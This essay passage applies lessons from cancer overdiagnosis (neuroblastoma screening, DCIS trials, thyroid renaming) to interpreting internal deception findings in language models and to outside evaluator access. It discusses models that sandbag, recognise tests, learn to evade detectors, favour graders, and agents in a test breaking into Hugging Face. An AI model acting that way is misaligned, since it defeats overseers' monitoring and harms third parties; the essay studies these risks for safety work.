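Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer of nerve cells, and in some infants it disappears without treatment. The tumours release substances that a urine test can detect, so in 1974 Japanese doctors began screening babies at six months. Early results looked excellent because most of the babies with tumours survived.

Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* explains that doctors had measured survival from the date of diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis lengthens that period even if the child dies at the same age. Overdiagnosis also inflates the survival rate. If ten of 20 children with dangerous tumours die, the survival rate is 50 per cent. If screening finds 20 more children whose tumours would have vanished, 30 of 40 survive, and the rate rises to 75 per cent even though the same ten children die.

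A large project in Quebec screened infants for neuroblastoma and compared the results with unscreened populations elsewhere in North America. It covered 476,603 children born between 1989 and 1994 and offered urine tests at three weeks and six months. According to *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?* (1997), 91 per cent had the first test and 76 per cent had the second. Science News' *No benefit from screening* reports that doctors found about twice as many cancers as expected, but the death rate over the next nine years was essentially the same.

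One possible explanation was that six months was too early, so German researchers tried screening at one year, when harmless tumours might have begun to shrink and dangerous ones to appear. They offered the test to about 2.6 million children and compared them with about 2.1 million who were not offered it (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2002). Parents of about 1.5 million children accepted.

The death rates were again very similar. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (2002) gives confidence intervals of 0.7 to 1.8 deaths per 100,000 screened children and 0.7 to 1.7 in the comparison group. The researchers estimated that screening overdiagnosed 7 in every 100,000 children tested, or about 100 in total. After these studies, Canada, the United States, Germany and Japan stopped their screening programmes.

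The urine test found tumours that would have vanished and missed many that later became deadly. Doctors could not fix both problems by adjusting the cut-off, because lowering it would find more harmless tumours and raising it would miss more deadly ones.

### Active surveillance for DCIS

Stopping a screening programme does not help people who already have a diagnosis. Doctors can offer some of them active surveillance, with regular check-ups and treatment only if the disease progresses. Researchers are testing this for DCIS, which surgeons usually remove. *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* cites studies in which 20 to 40 per cent of untreated cases became invasive over ten years. Most of these cases would not have needed surgery in that time, but the risk is too high to ignore.

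COMET, an American trial, randomly assigned women with low-risk DCIS to active monitoring or standard care. In the first results, released in December 2024, 4.2 per cent of the monitored women had invasive cancer in the affected breast after two years, compared with 5.9 per cent of those assigned to standard care, according to ESMO's *Active monitoring promising for women with low risk ductal carcinoma in situ*.

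A biopsy samples only part of the abnormal area, so it can miss an invasive tumour that surgery would reveal. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that monitoring prevents cancer. Interim results from the Dutch LORD trial, reported in March 2026, show how much this matters. EORTC's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS* gives the following figures after an average of about two years.

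| | Immediate surgery | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 363 | 1,060 |
| Invasive cancer found at the first operation | 29 | Not applicable |
| Invasive cancer found later | 4 | 63 |
| Total | 33 (9%) | 63 (6%) |

About 8 per cent of the women who had surgery already had invasive cancer. If the same share of the surveillance group had it at the start, that would be about 85 women, more than the 63 diagnosed so far. Some may therefore have undiagnosed cancers. Alternatively, the surveillance group may have been at lower risk from the start, since the trial randomised only its first 73 participants and let the others choose their group.

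The cancers found under surveillance averaged 9 mm, compared with 6 mm in the surgery group, but they were no more aggressive. The researchers call the results reassuring and want longer follow-up before guidelines change. HealthDay's *Active surveillance seems safe for grade 1 to 2 DCIS* (2026) notes that the trial's main measure is how many women are free of invasive cancer after ten years.

A Japanese trial, LORETTA, which gave women the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen without surgery, was less encouraging. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports an estimated five-year rate of invasive cancer of 9.8 per cent, above the trial's limit of 7 per cent. The confidence interval ran from 5.2 to 16.1 per cent, so the true rate could still be below the limit.

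Surgery does not eliminate the risk either. *Invasive breast cancer and breast cancer mortality after ductal carcinoma in situ* studied women in England who had DCIS removed. Among those with hormone-sensitive disease who had no hormone treatment, 7.3 per cent developed invasive cancer in the same breast within 15 years.

Surveillance also has drawbacks, including anxiety and repeated tests, and many patients are eventually treated anyway. But in COMET, monitored women reported physical and emotional health similar to that of women assigned to standard care (AACR's *COMET Trial Finds Quality of Life Similar Among Patients with Low-risk DCIS*). For now, surveillance looks like a reasonable choice for carefully selected women, but two years of follow-up is too short to show that it is safe for someone who may live another 30 years.

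### Taking the word "carcinoma" out of a name

Patients may find it hard to accept surveillance for something called cancer. Partly for this reason, an international panel in 2016 renamed the non-invasive form of "encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma" as "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. The panel included a psychiatrist and a patient advocate as well as pathologists, endocrinologists and a surgeon (Titus, 2016).

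*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and Tallini, 2016) based the name change on patients' outcomes. All 109 people with the non-invasive tumour were alive and free of the disease after at least ten years. Among 101 people with an invasive form, 12 had a recurrence, spread of the cancer or another bad outcome. Even with no bad outcomes among the 109, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n* when none of *n* patients has a bad outcome.

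With the new name, patients can avoid further treatment and the distress of a cancer diagnosis. They still need the first operation, because a pathologist has to examine the whole edge of the removed tumour to confirm that it has not invaded the surrounding tissue.

The main objection to a milder name is that if the pathologist misses a small area of invasion, a patient with a dangerous tumour will be told it is not cancer and may skip check-ups. The panel's system for scoring cell nuclei had a specificity of 90.1 per cent, so it wrongly accepted about one in ten of the other lesions used to test it, although scoring is only part of the diagnosis.

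The objection to renaming is stronger for DCIS than for NIFTP, where doctors had long follow-up and no bad outcomes. Removing "carcinoma" from the name of DCIS might reduce unnecessary surgery, but about 8 per cent of the women who had immediate surgery in the LORD trial already had invasive cancer. A new name would have to reassure women without suggesting that they can stop having check-ups.

### Overdiagnosis in language models

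An internal finding is overdiagnosed if researchers correctly identify a representation of deception or rule-breaking that would never have contributed to harmful behaviour. A model has to represent deception to write a crime story, recognise a scam or refuse a dishonest request. Some of these representations may support refusals, as the "unsafe and risky code" feature appeared to do under strong steering.

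A finding counts as overdiagnosis only if its label is right. If the "guilt" feature in the file-emptying episode responds to any kind of failure, reading it as guilt was a misclassification. If the model did represent its action as breaking a restriction, but that representation would never have led it to break a restriction that mattered, the finding was an overdiagnosis. The finding that the model suspected a test in the bank customer's conversation is another possible case, if the model would have offered a real customer the same help.

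Better labels would reduce misclassification but not overdiagnosis. Larger autoencoders may increase overdiagnosis, because they can pick out concepts that smaller ones miss. Developers would have to judge a monitor both by whether it detects the right concept and by how well it predicts harmful behaviour.

One sign of overdiagnosis would be that a flagged feature is equally common in well-behaved models. To check this, researchers would need to give the models the same tasks and avoid setting the threshold at a percentile of each model's own activity. Such a threshold would flag the same share of sessions in every model. A simpler test compares flagged sessions with similar unflagged ones from a single model. If harmful actions follow 2 per cent of the sessions in each group, the flag does not help to predict harm.

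A pattern like South Korea's would also suggest overdiagnosis. Suppose a developer adopts a more sensitive monitor and finds seven times as many "deception" cases, while the number of confirmed incidents stays flat. The extra cases may be harmless, but incidents could also stay flat because the developer fixed the problems it found, or because nobody noticed the successful deceptions. Just as Korean researchers could count deaths without relying on ultrasound, the developer would need to count incidents without relying on the monitor, for example by auditing what the model had changed or deleted.

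A developer could get the most direct evidence by copying a model, retraining one copy to remove the suspicious representation, and giving both copies the same tasks. This experiment is impossible with patients. If the unchanged copy caused no more harm than the retrained one, the retraining was probably unnecessary. Without this comparison, a developer could make the same mistake as the Japanese doctors. If it retrained every flagged model and none of them later misbehaved, the retraining would seem to work every time, even if none of the models had ever been dangerous.

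Unneeded retraining takes time and computing power, and it can do damage. Removing a representation that supports refusal could make a model more likely to help with misconduct. Training against a feature can also make later monitoring less reliable. If a developer warns about many findings that prove harmless, its staff and the public may take the next warning less seriously.

The opposite error is to dismiss a representation because it had no effect during tests. It might affect behaviour only when the model has more access, less supervision or a stronger incentive to cheat. If 3,000 flagged sessions contain no harmful action, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions at one in 1,000 sessions. A million similar sessions could still include up to 1,000 harmful actions. The limit doesn't apply to sessions unlike those tested, just as two years of follow-up can't establish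 a woman's risk after ten years.

The better response depends on whether people would notice the harm in time to reverse it. If they would, active surveillance is reasonable, provided the developer first checks whether the harm has already begun. The DCIS trials show how easily an initial examination can miss it. If the first failure could be irreversible, even a low probability of harm may exceed the action threshold. In that case, restricting the model's access would usually be better than retraining it, because a restriction is easy to lift and preserves the representation for further study.

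Developers could also rename some findings. "Represents deceptive content" is a more accurate name than "deception" for a feature that is active whenever a model reads about a fraud. A few weeks of uneventful tests would not be enough to call the feature harmless. The thyroid panel had at least ten years of follow-up on every patient with the non-invasive tumour, and a feature's effects can change with the next round of training.

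## Whether the medical model holds for AI findings

Graded categories, follow-up dates and reporting rules will work for language models only if a model is enough like a patient. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) borrows far more from medicine than these practices, proposing a clinical discipline for AI models with 15 branches, from anatomy to public health.

### What *Model Medicine* tested

Jeong, a doctor at a South Korean research institute, bases the project on a "structural isomorphism", meaning that doctors and engineers who investigate AI models do jobs with the same structure. A doctor can't see a patient's liver, so she looks for outward signs, orders tests, compares the results with known diseases, treats the patient and watches what happens. An engineer can't see why a model made something up and has to work through similar steps. Jeong does not claim that models are alive.

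Doctors and people who examine AI models both infer hidden faults from outward signs. So do people in many other jobs, such as mechanics who judge a jet engine by its vibrations. The resemblance is a good reason to look to medicine for ideas, but it doesn't show that a threshold or waiting time chosen for patients will suit a model.

Part of the project, Neural MRI, is working software that combines five ways of examining a model's structure and activations and presents the results like a radiologist's report. Jeong used it on three small open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Each model had to continue the sentence "The capital of France is" while the software switched off, doubled or replaced one component at a time. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer.

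| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | 0 of 30 | 8 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Alibaba) | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Jeong concludes that a scan taken before tuning can predict whether tuning will make a model more fragile. The evidence is thin, because the explanation comes from the same three models it is meant to explain, and the robustness test used a single sentence. The Gemma row also compares different answers, since the untuned model continued the sentence with "a" and the tuned one with "Paris".

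Jeong acknowledges that only the scans work, out of five planned layers of diagnosis. A method for profiling a model's behaviour has been designed, but nobody has validated it at scale. The remaining layers, which would cover a model's instructions, how those instructions affect it and how it changes over time, are still ideas, and the proposals for treatment are entirely theoretical.

The framework also has no category for a finding whose meaning is unknown. It sorts observations into normal and pathological, so the "guilt" feature in the file-emptying episode would have to be one or the other. It classes an internal anomaly that has not affected behaviour as a "latent condition", which assumes the anomaly is a disease.

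Two of the paper's scales come close to filling this gap. One grades severity from normal to severe, but it doesn't separate how serious a problem would be from how likely it is to exist. The other records where researchers saw a problem: only in an experiment (a "vulnerability"), in limited use (a "provisional disorder"), or in unrestricted use, where it caused harm (a "confirmed disorder"). The setting is worth recording, but it doesn't indicate how likely the worrying explanation is.

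Jeong introduced the second scale after making a mistake. In a simulation where AI agents traded and competed to survive, the model Mistral 7B survived 95 per cent of the time as a citizen and 15 per cent as a merchant. In the first case report, Jeong called this a disorder. Jeong later compared it to an irregular heartbeat that appears only on a treadmill, and reclassified it as a trait that could cause trouble under stress. A category for uncertain findings would have suited it from the start.

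### The argument for graded categories

The case for using medicine's categories on internal findings depends on six premises:

1. Findings in different models are similar enough for researchers to combine the evidence about them.
2. Researchers eventually learn which findings were dangerous.
3. Developers can afford to wait for more evidence.
4. Examining a model does not change what it does or what its activations show.
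5. Whoever grades a finding has no stake in the result.
6. People will not use the label "uncertain" to explain a finding away.

If all six were true, developers could adopt the medical system almost unchanged. None is entirely true even in medicine, so what matters is how badly each one fails for language models and whether developers can make up for it.

### 1. Combining evidence across models

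Two patients with the same variant share nearly all of their biology, so a laboratory in one country can use evidence from a patient in another. A feature, by contrast, is specific to one model and the autoencoder used to find it. Two models may each have a feature labelled "deception", but the features may respond to different texts and affect behaviour differently.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post about probes that detect deception, describes the resulting calibration problem. Researchers can't tell whether a probe's score is suspiciously high until they know what scores harmless models get. But those scores may depend on the model's training, such as a light adjustment or long reinforcement learning. Models also write at different lengths and in different styles, which can shift the scores for reasons unrelated to deception.

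An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a probe's scores on honest transcripts average 0.2 in model A and 0.4 in model B. In both models, these scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the deceptive transcripts score above 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest transcripts that score above 0.5 | 0.13% | 16% |
| Effect of such a score on the odds of deception | Multiplies them by about 370 | Multiplies them by about 3 |
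| Strength on the genetic scale | Very strong | Between supporting and moderate |

Someone who calibrated the probe on model A and then used it on model B would treat a weak hint as near proof.

Jeong met a similar difficulty when comparing the three small models. Gemma spread its activity across all its layers, while Llama concentrated it in the early ones, so each looked abnormal when judged against the other. Jeong's answer is to compare a model with itself, for example before and after a round of training. This needs no common standard, but it will miss a fault present from the beginning.

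Geneticists don't treat all genes alike either. FBN1, for example, has its own rules. Developers could calibrate each detector separately for each model. They could also combine findings only from versions that share most of their training, after checking that the feature responds to the same texts in each version. A network with random weights is another useful control, because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for a random network.

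It is therefore reasonable to combine evidence from closely related models, but a developer that releases a new model every few months will have to repeat the calibration each time. A public database like ClinVar would be less useful for AI models than it is for genetics, since a finding in one company's model would be only weak evidence about another's.

### 2. Learning which findings were dangerous

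A radiologist who calls a lump probably benign will usually find out from a biopsy or two years of follow-up whether that was right. AI researchers have few confirmed cases of deception or sabotage to learn from. Even a confirmed incident establishes only what the model did, not what a "deception" feature meant at the time. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* also points out that a model can produce deceptive-looking text without being deceptive.

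Researchers can create test cases by training a model to have a known flaw, such as deliberately doing badly on tests, and then check whether a detector finds it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and flies biologists use. According to the post, probes trained on a few examples of deception generalise surprisingly well, and may even work on models trained to underperform.

But a planted flaw is a good substitute for a natural one only if it works the same way inside the model. A model trained to fail tests may have learned to give wrong answers to certain types of questions, without aiming to mislead anyone. If researchers instead prompt a model to deceive, the probe may be detecting the prompt rather than deception. Jeong mentions a parallel in medicine, where drugs that work in cell cultures and animals often fail in clinical trials.

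Some of these problems have a practical remedy. For each flawed model, researchers could train a harmless twin on texts of the same length and style, and do this with several training methods. But they would need many models. Suppose a detector flags 18 of 20 flawed models and none of 20 harmless twins. By the 3/*n* rule, its false-alarm rate could still be 15 per cent, so a flag might multiply the odds of a flaw by only 6. To show that a flag is very strong evidence by the genetic standard, researchers would need to test about 1,200 harmless models without a false alarm. Testing thousands of transcripts from one model would not solve this, because those transcripts are not independent.

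The post argues that detectors of this kind only postpone the need to understand a model until someone has to validate the detector, though it allows that extensive tests of behaviour may turn out to be good enough. For now, planted flaws are better for exposing bad detectors than for certifying good ones, because a detector that misses a crude flaw will probably miss a subtle one, but a detector that catches a crude flaw may still miss a subtle one. Developers can still use categories such as "probably harmless", but they can't attach a percentage to them as radiologists do.

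### 3. The cost of waiting

When a doctor watches a lump for six months, one patient bears the risk, but a developer that watches a suspicious feature may put every user of the model at risk. If the model runs a million sessions a day and the fault causes harm in one session in 100,000, that is 10 harmful sessions a day and about 1,800 in six months. Every copy of the model also has the same fault, so the copies may fail together.

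Incidents in 2026 show that such harm can happen before a public release. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, companies then admitted to similar cases, including an attack on an Australian government website. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general has said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Nobody disputes that the attack happened, but the figure of 80 is an allegation in a new lawsuit.

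Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do serious damage inside the company that built it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. A developer therefore can't assume an uncertain finding is safe to leave alone until release.

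On the other hand, developers rarely need to wait as long as doctors do. A tumour takes months to grow, but a researcher could rerun the file-emptying task in an afternoon. When a question needs evidence from real use, a developer can limit the number of sessions instead of setting a date. With the same invented fault, the expected number of harmful sessions in a trial of 10,000 would be 0.1. The developer could also remove the riskiest tools until the trial ends.

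Tests carry some risk too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a plan to test a model before releasing it depends on keeping the model contained during the test. The medical habit of watching and waiting is a poor guide for a capable agent with internet access. The action threshold still applies, but the harm from a missed fault is multiplied by the number of times the model is used before the next check.

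### 4. Models that respond to being examined

Sequencing a genetic variant doesn't change it, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, therefore argues that outside evaluators need to see a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from wider access, but Anthropic's experiment in suppressing Mythos Preview's test awareness supports the concern.

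Training can also teach a model to favour what a grader wants over what the user has asked for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models did this more as reinforcement learning went on.

Medicine has milder versions of this problem. Some people's blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it, so doctors ask them to measure it at home. Developers can similarly take readings from ordinary use, as Anthropic did with its coding transcripts. But a model can also adapt to a detector if a developer trains it against one, and patients' bodies don't adapt to scans in this way.

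Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 10 are misaligned. A detector flags eight of those 10 and nine of the 90 harmless models. The table compares two ways of responding. In the retraining column, four of the eight flagged misaligned models lose the flaw, and the other four only learn not to activate the detector.

| | Discard the flagged models | Retrain until nothing is flagged |
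|---|---|---|
| Models left | 83 | 100 |
| Misaligned models left | 2 | 6 |
| Share misaligned | 2.4% | 6% |
| Flags on a second scan | 0 | 0 |

Retraining models and discarding them both improve on the original 10 per cent, but retraining leaves more than twice as much risk as discarding, and a second scan with the same detector can't reveal the difference. Even after discarding, any misaligned models that remain are ones the detector can't identify. A developer should therefore reserve at least one detector for the final check and never use it to train or choose models.

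In Jeong's standard case report, the examiner shows the model the diagnostic findings about it and records its response. This creates a related risk, because a model with lasting memory would retain information about what the examiner can detect. Jeong thinks the response is informative because the model might acknowledge the problem, deny it or simply agree to please the examiner, but the examiner would need independent evidence to tell these apart.

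The medical model assumes that a patient's results don't change because the patient is being tested. This assumption is false for the most capable AI models. A model that recognises a test has an incentive to appear harmless but seldom has one to appear dangerous. This weakens reassuring findings more than worrying ones, so a clean result should count for less than it would in a patient.

### 5. Who grades the findings

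Most internal findings about commercial models come from the companies that built them, which may be biased because a worrying finding can delay a product. The software they use may be biased too. Anthropic uses Claude to sort its flagged transcripts, and a model from the same family as the one being examined may have the same blind spots. Academic work has this problem as well. Jeong credits versions of Gemini with analysing the survival simulation, which compared four models, including a Gemini model.

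Genetic laboratories also grade their own findings, but they usually gain little from calling a variant benign instead of pathogenic. Other laboratories can classify the same variant from their own patients, and ClinVar shows where they disagree. ClinGen's expert panels also publish classifications that no single laboratory can block.

AI companies promised something comparable in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

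Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, had begun receiving this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

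OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
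- Goodfire will examine the internals of models during training.

Goodfire comes closest to being a second reader of internal findings. However, ITPro reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it discovers.

The table compares a genetics panel with the two arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | ClinGen expert panel | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
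|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | ClinGen | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the reviewer can examine | Published evidence and laboratories' submissions | Most of what internal risk teams can see | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff |
| Power over publication | No laboratory can block a classification | Anthropic can redact details | OpenAI can redact details and must confirm some statements by employees |

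thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Several researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often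 approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope. The company replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but insists that the pledge remains unmet.

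Gyges also objects to Anthropic's arrangement, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges raised this objection in September, before the terms were public. METR's right to publish without a veto partly addresses it, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

Time and staff are a further limit. Mother Jones reported that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. ClinGen's panels also have far more variants than they can review, but they can still review a variant the following year.

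The new evaluators see much more than a genetics panel does, but they must get a closed model's activations from its developer. A genetics panel doesn't depend on a company in this way, because anyone who finds a variant can study it. Having someone other than the company choose the evaluator would help. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one.

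For internal findings, a developer could start smaller by giving an evaluator a random sample of its findings, including ones it has dismissed. Both sides would grade the sample before seeing each other's answers. Publishing how often they disagreed would give outsiders a rough measure of the developer's bias without exposing the findings. Until something like this exists, readers should treat a developer's judgment that a finding is "probably harmless" as the opinion of an interested party.

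### 6. What the word "uncertain" allows

A company that reports likely deception in its model has to delay a launch or explain why it didn't, but if it calls the same finding uncertain, it can promise more research and carry on. It can cite medical practice as an excuse, since a variant of uncertain significance should not change a patient's treatment. It can do this without lying, because under the genetic standard even a finding that is 80 per cent likely to be dangerous counts as uncertain.

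Without the label "uncertain significance", staff would have to choose between "dangerous" and "harmless". With a deadline approaching, they would usually choose "harmless", because nearly every ambiguous finding has an innocent explanation that someone could accept. The first report on Mistral 7B shows that a forced choice can also err toward "dangerous". An open entry at least leaves a record that an investigator can check after an incident.

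Which effect is larger probably depends on what the label obliges people to do. If it creates no duties, it will attract the findings that a company would rather forget. Four rules would make it less convenient:

- **A probability range.** Each uncertain finding gets a rough range or a subclass like VUS-high, so that a likely danger can't hide among faint suspicions.
- **An expiry date.** If the date passes and nobody has done the planned test, the developer restricts the model as if the worrying explanation were correct. The label stays "uncertain", because a missed deadline is not evidence of anything.
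- **Limits on extensions.** Only someone outside the team that built the model can extend the date, and that person has to give a reason in writing.
- **Conditions for changing the label.** Before the test, the developer writes down which results would move the finding up or down, as in the register entry for the emptied files.

Jeong already uses conditions of this kind to decide when a model's trait becomes a disorder. The trait must appear in many contexts, resist adjustment, impair the model's performance and cause harm. Written criteria are better than case-by-case judgement, but requiring harm would be dangerous for a finding about sabotage, because nobody could upgrade the finding until the sabotage had succeeded. For severe harms, bad behaviour in a contained test should be enough to upgrade a finding.

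Strict rules may have side effects. An expiry date could tempt staff to clear a finding with a quick, weak test, so they should specify the test beforehand. Staff might also stop recording doubtful findings to avoid the follow-up work. Logging every flag automatically would make such omissions harder.

An outside evaluator could check whether the rules are working by re-examining a random sample of uncertain findings. Suppose a developer has 200 of them, and the evaluator concludes that 10 in a sample of 50 had enough evidence for a more serious label. The best estimate is that 40 of the 200 are in the wrong category, although with a sample that small the true number could be from about 20 to 67. Even 20 would justify re-examining the other 150.
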